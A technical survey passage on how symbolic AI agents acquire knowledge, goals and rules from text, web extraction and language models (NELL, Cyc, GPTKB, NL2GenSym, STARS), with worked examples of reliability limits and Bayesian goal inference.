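To test whether NELL's reading was improving, the team recreated the system as it was at 12 points between 2010 and late 2016. Each version listed its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations, and people judged a sample of about 11,000 predictions. The team used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when correct items are nearer the top of the list. The score rose over the period but stayed below about 0.6. The earlier 74% is the share of beliefs that were correct, so the two figures aren't comparable.

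Accuracy also varied widely around the average. For rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, well over 95% of the 1,000 most confident predictions were correct. For machine learning authors and countries' capitals, the figure was well below 50%. This is partly because some categories have few members. After NELL had found all the planets, it went on to propose "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". Likewise, there are only about 200 countries, so most of a list of 1,000 different capitals must be wrong.

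People helped NELL mainly by marking beliefs as false. They did this 85,088 times over the first 802 iterations, an average of 1,467 times a month, or 2.4 times a month for each category or relation. Project members did most of this in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers did most of it later. NELL held tens of millions of beliefs, so people corrected roughly one in a thousand.

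### Semantic drift

A system that trains on its own output can gradually lose the meaning that people gave a category, because one wrong fact leads it to extract others like it. Researchers call this semantic drift. NELL's category for sports team positions had many correct members, such as "quarterback" and "first base". But NELL also learned to classify phrases ending in "layer" as sports positions, and it added "defence layer" and "cloud layer". It may have learned this from the word "player", which ends in the same letters.

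Once "cloud layer" is in the store, it becomes a training example for every learner. The spelling learner's confidence in "layer" rises. The learner that uses surrounding words now trains on sentences about the weather, so it could propose phrases that lack that spelling and have no connection with sport.

The main defence is to add a competing category. If the ontology had included a category for parts of the atmosphere and declared that none of them was a sports position, "cloud layer" would have become a negative example for sports positions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the category of machine-learning authors, where many of the errors were computer scientists from other fields. But people have to foresee which categories will be needed, and the risk of drift increases with time. NELL first found frequently mentioned emotions, including "gladness" and "loneliness".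 Years later it was adding "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness", along with phrases that weren't emotions.

Agreement between learners is also some protection. It can even reveal how accurate they are without anyone checking their answers. Suppose two learners answer yes or no, with accuracies *a* and *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

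When three learners make errors independently, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, and each learner is better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. NELL's learners did not make fully independent errors, so the researchers relaxed that assumption. Their estimates for 15 categories then differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average.

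This impressive result depends on the learners making mostly different mistakes. If they have all trained on a store that lists "cloud layer" as a sports position, they can all agree and be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues concede more generally that a learner working alone can detect whether its beliefs are consistent, but never whether they are correct.

### Cyc's web experiment

Unlike NELL, Cyc had a large body of hand-written knowledge to check candidates against. In the mid-2000s, Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues used Cyc to collect simple facts from the web, in an experiment described in *Searching for Common Sense*. They picked 134 relations that worked well in searches, such as founding dates and prime ministers. For each relation, Cyc filled one slot with a term it knew a lot about and left the other blank, as in `(foundingDate AfricanNationalCongress ?WHEN)`. It turned the query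 into English phrases, sent them to Google and looked next to each match for words of the right type, in this case a date.

The run produced 1,016 candidate facts from 348 queries. Cyc first compared them with its own knowledge. It then turned each remaining candidate back into English and searched again, and rejected it if no page contained the wording. The published counts, which leave one fact unaccounted for, are:

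| Outcome | Facts |
|---|---|
| Contradicted Cyc's knowledge | 4 |
| Already in Cyc, or easily proved from it | 384 |
| Not found in the second search | 566 |
| Survived | 61 |

About 6% of the candidate facts, 61 in all, passed every one of Cyc's checks. This left a human reviewer far less to read, but the reviewer found that only 32 of the 61, or 52%, were true.

Cyc used its hand-built knowledge to eliminate 384 redundant facts but only four false ones, such as the claim that Iran is north of itself. These counts somewhat understate the knowledge's contribution, because Cyc also used it to ignore words of the wrong type before they became candidates. But Cyc could not use it to reject a false date for the founding of the Jewish Defense League, and the second search wrongly confirmed that date.

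The second search probably also discarded more true facts than Matuszek and colleagues suggest. The reviewer checked a sample of 53 rejected facts and found that eight were true. The researchers conclude that the search correctly identified 80% of the new true facts, or 32 out of 40, but that calculation includes all the survivors and only about a tenth of the rejects. If the sample was typical, the 566 rejects contained about 85 true facts, and the search kept only 32 out of 117, or 27%. The researchers argue that such losses are tolerable because the web can always supply more candidates. This is reasonable if the aim is to collect many facts, but less so if the agent needs a particular one.

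### Turning a language model into a knowledge base

A large language model is trained on a great deal of text, so a program can query it directly for facts. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB this way on a large scale in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. Their program first queried a model for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush. The answers mentioned MIT, so it queried the model about MIT next, and it continued with the things mentioned in each new set of answers. It also merged relation names that meant the same thing, such as `isA` and `instanceOf`.

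The run ended ten links away from Bush, a limit that Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, describe as artificial, so the model may have had much more to give. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the process with a stronger model. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, then changed the method to separate things that share a name. The accuracy figures below come from automatic checks of about 1,000 facts per version against web pages:

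| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Facts | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Cost of model use | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

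The latest version cost about a dollar for every 5,500 facts. Hu and colleagues cite estimates of $2 to $6 per fact for knowledge bases built by hand and 1 to 15 cents for earlier automatic ones.

The accuracy figures exaggerate the improvement. In the first version, another 61% of the facts were "plausible", meaning they were consistent with the web pages but did not appear in them. Only 5% of facts in v1.5 fell between true and false, so the judging probably changed along with the model. GPTKB 2.0 also attaches a short description to every entity. The companion paper *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of true facts fell to 80% when the automatic judge could not see the description. That may be the fairer comparison with v1.5, which identified entities by name alone. People who checked smaller samples rated 75% of the facts in v1.5 true and 94.5% of those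 in 2.0.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge base elicited from a language model, is much more accurate than older collections extracted from text but significantly less accurate than those curated by people. Its accuracy is also lower than the usual tests of language models would suggest. Those tests only cover topics their designers thought of, whereas GPTKB also covers obscure topics that come up in the model's output.

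### Consistency and identity

Marriage is mutual, so a knowledge base that lists A as married to B should also list B as married to A. Only 8,000 of the 318,000 marriage facts in the first GPTKB had a matching reverse fact, and Hu and colleagues found the same weakness in v1.5. An agent that treats missing facts as false could therefore conclude that Anna is married to Ben but Ben is not married to Anna. A programmer can fix this with the rule `spouse(X, Y) if spouse(Y, X)`, though the rule will also add the reverse of every marriage that the model hallucinated.

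The model's answers also vary between attempts. Hu and colleagues asked the first model about Bush 100 times. Most answers fell into two groups, one averaging 21 facts and the other 38. Even within the first group, the average overlap between answers was only 0.67, partly because the model worded the same fact in different ways.

Merging two different entities is more dangerous, because it can combine true statements into false ones. If a store identifies things by name, the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* become a single entity with a mayor and a director. To prevent this, GPTKB 2.0 retrieves the five most similar entities whenever a new name appears. It gives the model their descriptions and the triple containing the name, and the model decides whether the name refers to one of them. If it doesn't, the model writes a description of the new entity, and the program compares this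 with any existing entities of the same name.

When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, 365 were listed as members of the eurozone, compared with 30 in GPTKB 2.0. The correct number was 21, and the remaining excess came from confusing countries with their governments. A manual check of 100 pairs of entities that shared a name but that the program had kept apart found no mistakes. The program was less reliable when it treated two different names as the same entity, making mistakes in 9 of 100 cases.

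GPTKB 2.0 is still awkward for a symbolic agent to use. It has 207,633 relations, compared with NELL's 461, and many are as specific as `distanceToDresden`. A rule about `distance(X, Y, D)` will never match `distanceToDresden` facts, even if they are all true. The website shows how the program reached each fact and which entities it considered, but there is no supporting document, so anyone who doubts a fact has to search for evidence from scratch.

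### Why accuracy per fact misleads

An agent usually combines several facts to reach a conclusion, and all of them have to be true for the reasoning to be sound. Suppose the robot extracted these five facts from a parcel label, the newsletter and a building guide:

```
addressed(parcel7, payroll)
runs(jordan_lee, payroll)
office(jordan_lee, room12)
floor(room12, 2)
serves(lift, 2)
```

From them it infers that it should take parcel 7 up in the lift to room 12. If each fact has a 90% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. The chance falls quickly as proofs get longer:

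| Accuracy per fact | All 5 premises true | All 20 premises true |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5% (GPTKB v1.5, automatic check) | 25% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 94.5% (GPTKB 2.0, human check) | 75% | 32% |

Each of the five premises would have to be about 98% reliable to give a 90% chance that all of them are true. A conclusion can still be true if a premise is false, for example if somebody else in room 12 deals with payroll, but the agent then has no good reason to believe it.

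Facts are not independent when they share a source or a processing step. Here the second and third facts come from the same sentence in the newsletter. If the program picked the wrong Jordan, both are false. If these two facts are always true or false together, the robot in effect relies on four independent facts, and the chance that all five are true rises to 66%. That chance would be 90% if all five were always true or false together, and 50% if no two were ever false together. For five facts that are each 90% reliable, the true figure must lie between 50% and 90%, and the average accuracy alone cannot narrow that range.

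A second proof of a conclusion also adds less support when it shares a premise with the first. If two separate proofs each have a 59% chance of having only true premises, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them does. But if both depend on the same fact about Jordan, and that fact has a 90% chance of being true, the combined chance cannot exceed 90%, however many more proofs the robot finds that use the fact.

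The calculation also assumes that the premises are as reliable as the average fact in the store. But accuracy can differ greatly between relations, as NELL's results show, so a proof about capitals deserves much less trust than one about rivers. The engine's search makes the problem worse, because it looks for any chain of facts that leads to a conclusion, and false facts create chains that wouldn't otherwise exist. If the store merges Munich the film with Munich the city, for example, the engine could prove that Steven Spielberg directed the capital of Bavaria.

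## Using language models to write goals, rules and plans

GPTKB uses a language model as a source of facts, but a model can also translate a task description from ordinary language into a goal, rule or plan in the agent's notation. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) note that people generally do this translation for cognitive systems. They had a model turn descriptions of classes of problems into specifications that an existing reasoning program could use.

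The translated expression goes into a symbolic store because a language model has no reliable place to keep it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, note that a knowledge base has a "tell" operation, which adds a fact that stays until something removes it, while a model has no real equivalent. If someone types the name of a company's new chief executive into a prompt, the model can use it in that session, but its weights stay the same, so the name isn't available to the next user. Retraining on the new fact is expensive and also changes the model in other ways.

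### From a request to a stored goal

Most systems follow roughly the same sequence. The model receives the request, a description of the notation and usually some examples, and writes a formal expression. A parser checks the syntax. Another program then tests the content by looking for conflicts with the agent's existing knowledge or by running the expression in a simulator. If a check fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries again. Once the expression passes, the system loads it so the agent can act on it.

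Suppose the dispatcher types "Take parcel 7 to room 12, but only if Jordan is in", because she doesn't want the parcel left in an empty office. The model's first attempt contains `present(jordan)`, which is not in the robot's vocabulary, so the check fails. The second attempt is:

```
Goal   at(parcel7, room12) & in(jordan_lee, room12)
```

The syntax is correct, the store contains every name, and the simulated robot can achieve the goal. But the model has turned the dispatcher's condition for making the delivery into something for the robot to bring about. If Jordan is at lunch and the plan library contains a plan for paging staff, the robot will page her, and the goal will succeed when she returns to her office. A correct translation would keep the goal `delivered(parcel7, room12)` and add `in(jordan_lee, room12)` to the context of every plan the robot could use to deliver this parcel.

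The repair step made no difference here because it responds only to errors that a check has found, and the only error found was an unknown word. A test run would help if it started from a state in which the intended and written goals lead to different behaviour. The robot does the same thing under both goals when Jordan is at her desk, so somebody has to think of testing the case where she is out of the building, which makes the paging obvious.

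The program could also turn the formal goal back into English and ask the dispatcher to confirm it. She would probably object to "Get parcel 7 and Jordan Lee to room 12". A fixed template is safer here than a language model, because a model that can see the original request might repeat its wording and hide the mistake.

### Valid syntax and correct meaning

Researchers have measured this kind of error in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input format for planning programs. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2025) gave language models English descriptions of planning tasks, such as rearranging blocks, and compared the resulting PDDL files with correct ones. Their program checks whether two files describe the same problem, even if they are worded differently.

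Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About 70% of the files would therefore have passed both a syntax check and a trial run of the planner, even though they described the wrong problem.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the two checks are no better at finding the ones that remain. Zuo and colleagues could find them because they had a correct file for every description, and a dispatcher who already had the correct file would not need a translation. The figures may also overstate the risk for an agent that is already running. A PDDL file can be wrong about the starting state as well as the goal, but a running agent can take the starting state from its own beliefs and needs the model only for the goal.

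### NL2GenSym and the water jugs

Soar rules are harder to write than a single goal, because a working program needs many of them and they have to fit together. NL2GenSym, the system that Yuan and colleagues tested on water-jug puzzles, gives a language model two jobs. As the generator it writes rules, and as the critic it suggests improvements. Each round has five steps:

1. A search program retrieves five passages about Soar and ten rule fragments that seem relevant to the puzzle.
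2. The generator writes a complete set of rules, using the puzzle's description, the retrieved material, the best earlier rule set and the critic's latest suggestions.
3. Soar runs the rules. A run that goes beyond 500,000 decision cycles without reaching the target volume counts as a failure.
4. The critic receives the rules, a trace of the run and the number of cycles, and writes suggestions in English. In one case it pointed out a misplaced comparison that had caused a syntax error, and an impasse that had trapped the agent in an endless loop.
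5. If the rules are the best so far, the system stores them as an example for later rounds.

Yuan and colleagues tested NL2GenSym on 100 puzzles, 80 with two jugs and 20 with three. They compared it with a basic set of hand-written rules, and with models that wrote rules after seeing either no example or the hand-written set as their one example.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average cycles when solved | Multiple of the minimum |
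|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 84 | 27,019 | 3,390 |
| Either model, no example | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55 | 20,344 | 2,553 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66 | 20,670 | 2,593 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 14.1 | 1.76 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91 | 15.8 | 1.98 |

The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 86% and solutions that average 1.98 times the minimum number of cycles, but these figures come from different models. Gemini solved 86% at 1.76 times the minimum, and Qwen solved 91% at 1.98 times.

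The generated rules were much faster than the hand-written ones, but the overall success rates don't show that they were slightly less dependable on puzzles the hand-written rules could already solve. On the 70 easy, medium and three-jug puzzles, the hand-written rules never failed, while NL2GenSym failed on seven with Gemini and five with Qwen. On the 30 hard puzzles, the hand-written rules solved only 14 because they ran out of cycles, while NL2GenSym solved 23 with Gemini and 26 with Qwen.

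Yuan and colleagues deliberately left the hand-written rules unoptimised. A fairer comparison would have been with rules from an experienced Soar programmer that included, for example, one against returning to a state the agent had already visited. NL2GenSym generated that rule for one puzzle in its seventeenth round. The cycle counts also cover only the finished rules, not the cycles Soar used to run earlier drafts.

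### What people prepared for NL2GenSym

The researchers gave the model more than the puzzle's description. They organised material from Soar's official website into 13 modules on its syntax and workings, along with 22 categories of reusable rule fragments. Some of the fragments came from existing water-jug programs and included strategies such as look-ahead search. The first "seed" example was the hand-written rule set, which could already solve most of the puzzles. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve and adapt a working program. It doesn't test a task that nobody has programmed before, which is where Yuan and colleagues say manual coding is least feasible.

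They also removed parts of the system one at a time. The success rate fell by 23 percentage points without the critic, by 17 without the modules on Soar, and by 14 without the stored examples other than the seed. In all three cases, the average number of cycles rose to thousands of times the minimum. This suggests that every part matters, but the comparison is not fully consistent. The paper lists Gemini as the model for these runs but gives Qwen's efficiency figures for the complete system.

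The generated rules can be very narrow. The published sample for one puzzle refers to a seven-litre jug, a nine-litre jug and a target of one litre, so it would not work for other sizes. The library's own rule for filling a jug works for any size.

Another published rule contains a mistake that the test runs didn't expose. The puzzle is to measure two litres with a four-litre and a nine-litre jug, and the rule is supposed to stop the agent from emptying a jug that is already empty. As printed, it rejects the `empty` operator whenever either jug is empty, without checking which jug the operator would empty, so when the small jug is empty it also rejects emptying a full large one. The rule's name, "reject empty when full", matches neither its purpose nor its effect.

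Yet this rule set solved the puzzle in an average of 13 cycles, against a minimum of 11. The other published rules favour filling the small jug and pouring it into the large one. On that route the agent empties a jug only once, when the other jug holds three litres, so the faulty condition never applies. Yuan and colleagues print only part of the rule set, and another rule may compensate for the error. But the example shows how a faulty rule can run without errors in a program that reaches its goal.

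Water-jug puzzles suit this method unusually well because the description is exact, the agent knows everything about the jugs, and a program can check the result by comparing two numbers. For such tasks, the experiment is good evidence that running the rules and reporting what happened helps a model far more than a single example does. It is no evidence about requests like the dispatcher's, where the hard part is working out what she wants. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real problems are often ambiguous and noisy, that repeated rounds are costly, and that the rules don't improve steadily from one round to the next.

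### A robot that checks its own goals

In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) studied requests that depend more on circumstances. Their Soar agent controls a simulated one-armed robot that tidies a kitchen, puts away groceries and clears an office. The agent needs a goal for each object, such as "the can is in the recycling bin". An earlier version asked a person for these goals, but the new one asks a language model and checks the answers, using a method called STARS (Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection).

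The agent first collects several likely goals from the model. For each one, it checks whether it can parse the sentence, whether it can see every object the sentence mentions, and whether the robot can pick up whatever it would have to move. If a proposed goal is to put the dish rack in the cabinet, the agent finds that it can't grasp the rack. It sends the proposal back with the comment "No. Rack is not grabbable" and collects new proposals. Once it has a list of workable goals, it prompts a model to pick the most reasonable one.

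A person can then approve or reject the choice. For a mug in the dish rack, the agent asks whether the goal is that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed. If the person says no, the agent offers another goal from the list. A person who rejects every goal on the list has to state the right one. The agent then plans the actions itself and stores what it has learned, so it can repeat the task without the model or the person.

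Kirk and colleagues compared STARS with their previous method, which filled in a prompt template and took the model's most probable answer. They counted an object as a success only if the robot put it where the user wanted it and left things like the refrigerator door in the right state. Across the three tasks, the previous method handled 35 to 66% of the objects correctly without human help, and STARS handled 77 to 94%. With a person confirming the goals, STARS reached 100%, and the person needed 52 to 68% fewer words than with the previous method. Most of the person's words were answers to yes-or-no questions.

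The 100% overstates how well the method works, because the person supplies the correct goal whenever the model has not. The results without human help are a better measure. STARS eliminates many goals that the robot could not achieve, so the remaining failures are probably mostly achievable goals that the user didn't want. For example, some people keep cereal in the cupboard and others in the pantry, and the robot cannot tell which a user prefers by looking at the kitchen.

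The kitchen contained 35 objects, so a user may have to answer dozens of confirmation questions and might stop reading them carefully. The agent then stores whatever the user approved. This let it complete every task in the experiment correctly the second time without asking anyone, but it would also keep a goal that the user approved by mistake.

*Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024) uses a language model to write production rules, the if-then rules of a cognitive architecture, and replaces human supervision with careful prompting and self-reflection. This saves the user time, but reviewing its own output gives the model no new information about a particular user, such as where they keep the cereal.

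### Translating conversation for an agent

The damage a mistranslation can do depends on where the language model is used in the system. ChatBDI (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) places it between the user and a BDI agent. The model turns the user's sentence into a message with a performative, such as `tell` or `achieve`, and turns the agent's replies back into ordinary language. The agent's engine and plans are unchanged, so it can do only what its programmer has provided for.

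The model can still choose the wrong performative. Suppose the dispatcher types "Parcel 7 in room 12, please". If the model writes an `achieve` message, the robot delivers the parcel. If it writes a `tell` message, the robot adds the belief that the parcel is already there. If the robot had a stored goal of getting the parcel to room 12, it would then drop that goal as complete.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a Soar agent that helps in a kitchen. A language model would translate what people say into simpler or formal expressions and supply general knowledge. The agent would compare each of the model's replies with what it knows about the kitchen, and could ask the person before acting on it.

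Lindes and Skiker show why the translation needs knowledge of the situation. "The knife" may mean the one somebody just used. "The third drawer down" requires counting, and "the silverware drawer" requires knowing what people keep in it. The meaning of a verb can also depend on its object, since "cook a potato" and "cook dinner" call for very different actions. They tested three such problems in small experiments with ChatGPT but had not yet built the complete system.

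### A symbolic program in charge

*Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, 2026) proposes having people draw a diagram of the goals and the permitted ways of achieving them. The diagram is then translated, without a language model, into IndiGolog, a logic-based language for programming agents that sense and plan while they run. The resulting program controls what happens and in what order, and uses a language model only for specific jobs.

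One example is a meeting scheduler. A symbolic organiser contacts the participants, and a language model extracts three lists of times from each email reply: when the person is available, when they would prefer to meet, and when they could come if necessary. The program adds these as facts, and a separate symbolic solver picks the time.

Because the overall procedure is formal, a program can search it for dangerous sequences of steps. For example, it could check that the scheduler never tries to choose a time before it has received replies from every important participant. If the language model handled the whole task, nobody could check this in advance, because the procedure would not be fixed beforehand.

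This guarantee does not cover the content of the lists. Suppose a participant writes "I can do Tuesday if the review moves", and the model lists Tuesday as available. The scheduler may then book a meeting that the participant can't attend, even though the list has the right format, Tuesday is a permitted value, and every participant has replied. Banihashemi and colleagues report no measurements, and they leave open whether models interpret such messages accurately enough and when users should check the results.

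### HARMONIC and new concepts

*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot architecture of the same name that moves the language model further from the decisions, and tests it in two demonstration systems. The architecture's upper layer, OntoAgent, holds explicit knowledge, chooses goals and plans, and issues commands such as `DROP(key, at-position1)`. The lower layer turns each command into movements and can override it to avoid a collision. The designers accept that people must provide knowledge about each new domain, and they are developing tools in which language models help them do so. The model's mistakes can then reach the robot only through the robot's stored knowledge, which people can inspect beforehand.

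*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, describes how a language model could do this work. It starts from OntoAgent's ontology of about 9,000 concepts and its lexicon of about 30,000 word senses. When the agent reads a sentence with an unknown word, it analyses the rest of the sentence and uses the result to limit what the word can mean. From "He baked a strudel for dessert", for example, it can infer that a strudel is a baked good, because that is what people bake.

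The researchers gave Claude 4.5 these resources and a nine-sentence text about replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. The agent had flagged six unknown words and two missing senses in its analysis, and had interpreted "power panel" as a building board related to energy. Claude proposed nine dictionary entries and two new concepts. One concept, `POWER-PANEL`, described a device that distributes electricity and whose parts include a circuit breaker and a door.

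The validation rules require, among other things, that a new concept differ from its siblings, have only properties its ancestors allow, and have values of the right type. A circuit breaker, for example, can be part of a device because it is a physical object. If a proposal contradicts an inherited property, a person reviews it, since the contradiction may be an exception, as penguins are to the rule that birds fly.

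All the proposals passed, but the entry for "fuse" uses the concept `CIRCUIT-BREAKER` with some extra constraints. The text was about replacing a fuse, which is necessary when one blows, whereas a tripped breaker usually only needs resetting. A type check doesn't distinguish the two because both are physical objects. Nirenburg and colleagues deliberately accept an imperfect match if it supports the inferences the agent needs, because a new concept for every word would make the ontology hard to maintain. Whether this match is good enough depends on the extra constraints, and a maintenance robot is more likely than most agents to need the distinction.

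They criticise other systems for weaker validation. They argue that an agent may complete a task despite incorrect knowledge, and that rules that run without errors may still do the wrong thing. NL2GenSym's test is stricter than they suggest, because it requires the rules to reach the target as well as run without errors, but the faulty `empty` rule supports their general argument.

Nirenburg and colleagues' own experiment has a similar weakness, because the language model carried out every step of the acquisition, including checks that ordinary code could perform. The published account of the model's reasoning is a reconstruction, and the researchers do not claim that it matches what the model computed. Passing validation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if a separate program had applied the rules. The researchers present the work as a first test of viability and did not measure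 accuracy at scale.

### Automated Reasoning checks

In August 2025, Amazon Web Services made generally available a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. The service evaluates answers and does not choose actions, so it is not a symbolic agent, but its rules go through much the same sequence. A customer uploads a document, such as a parental leave policy. A language model extracts variables and logical rules from it, and the customer can review, edit and test them. When the chatbot later answers an employee's question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables. A logic solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.

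Suppose the policy grants leave "after twelve months". The model could write either of these rules:

```
eligible if months_employed > 12
eligible if months_employed >= 12
```

An employee who has worked for exactly twelve months qualifies under the second rule but not the first. The solver will apply either rule without error, so the reviewer has to notice the difference and find out which one the company intended. A model also translates what employees write, and the customer doesn't review that translation. If an employee writes "I've been here about a year", the model has to turn that into a number before the solver can use it.

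Amazon claims "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the service, which is the company's own best-case figure. Researchers at Amazon describe a system of the same general design in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025). The system translates each statement several times and compares the versions. They report soundness above 99%, meaning that the system very rarely approved a statement that did not follow from the rules. This is valuable in a regulated industry, but a system can also achieve it by approving very little. How many correct answers the system fails to approve and how often the extracted rules differ from the document matter just as much to a customer. An independent test would have to measure both, on policies that Amazon did not choose.

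## Inferring goals from behaviour

A language model can translate a request only after someone makes it, but people pursue many goals without stating them. For example, a clerk might carry the post to room 12 every morning without telling anyone. If the delivery robot could infer her goal from her movements, it could open doors for her or take over the round.

### Inverse planning

A planning program starts from a goal and finds actions that reach it. Inverse planning reasons in the opposite direction. The program assumes that the person acts roughly sensibly, works out how likely each observed action would be under each candidate goal, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

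P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability of a goal before the robot has seen any actions, and P(goal | actions) is its probability after the robot has seen them. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the robot thinks the clerk is equally likely to be taking the post to room 12 or room 9. She turns left at the first junction and right at the second. Someone going to room 12 would make each of these turns with probability 0.8, and someone going to room 9 would make each with probability 0.4:

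| | Room 12 | Room 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 50% | 50% |
| First turn | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| After scaling | 67% | 33% |
| Second turn | 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.53 | 0.33 × 0.4 = 0.13 |
| After scaling | 80% | 20% |

The calculation treats the turns as independent evidence. If the left-hand passage at the second junction were locked, everyone would turn right there whatever their goal, and the estimate should stay at 67%. The program also considers only the goals on its list, so the two percentages will add up to 100 even if the clerk is going somewhere else, such as the kitchen.

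The probability of each step usually comes from the Boltzmann model, in which people prefer cheaper options but don't always take them:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost is what it would take to reach the goal if the person began with that action, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost always takes the lowest-cost option. If β is 1.4 per minute and one of two routes is a minute shorter, she takes the shorter one about 80% of the time. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) computes the costs by running a standard search algorithm on a formal description of the surroundings. It also gives nearby goals a higher starting probability.

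Planning for every candidate goal takes a lot of computation, and people don't plan everything in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) therefore models people as planning a little, acting, and planning again. This reduces computation and lets the program infer the goal of someone who backtracks or makes an irreversible mistake. A later method, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), doesn't need a fixed list of goals. In a game where players spell words with lettered blocks, it proposes "pink" as a goal after a player puts *i* on *n*.

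Language models can do part of the calculation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a model predicts what a person would do under each goal, and the system compares these predictions with what the person did. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) instead has the model score the candidate goals directly, so there is no separate planning step to check.

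### Combining actions with words

People often give instructions that make sense only alongside what they are doing. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous in a room with three red keys, unless the listener can see which door the speaker is heading for. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system for such cases. For each candidate goal, CLIPS plans the steps that the person and the assistant would take together. It selects a few notable steps that the person might mention, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to use the words she did to express them. CLIPS combines this estimate with the likelihood of her movements given that goal.

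CLIPS does not use the assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's goal, because an assistant that had stood still so far might otherwise conclude that the person's goal required no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 grid puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems such as laying a table. They measured the average probability that each method gave to the person's true goal:

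| Method | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | – |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so actions alone provided very little information about the goal in these puzzles. No method could reach 1, because the goal was ambiguous in some puzzles. GPT-4V, an early model that accepts images, was given only the final frame of an animation that the 100 human participants watched, so its score is weak evidence about current models. CLIPS also had the advantage of choosing from a short list that always contained the right answer.

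A robot helping in a kitchen has no such list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called BALI, in which a language model proposes possible dishes and revises them as the person cooks. The robot plans a few steps ahead and picks an action that suits the likely dishes and the person's stated preferences, such as "sweet" or "healthy". It can also ask the person a question, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had left to future work.

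BALI asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds the penalty for interrupting. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. As a share of that maximum, the entropy in the clerk's example is 1 at the start, 0.92 after her first turn and 0.72 after her second. If the penalty were 0.8 on this scale, the robot would ask after the first turn but not after the second. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking too often. The robot chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, "warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a parfait.

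Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions and recorded how often the robot's best guess was the right dish, along with the number of unnecessary steps:

| Method | Best guess correct | Extra steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 13.1 |
| Large language model alone | 45.4% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| GOOD, which infers goals from dialogue | 56.7% | 13.4 |
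| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 3.1 |

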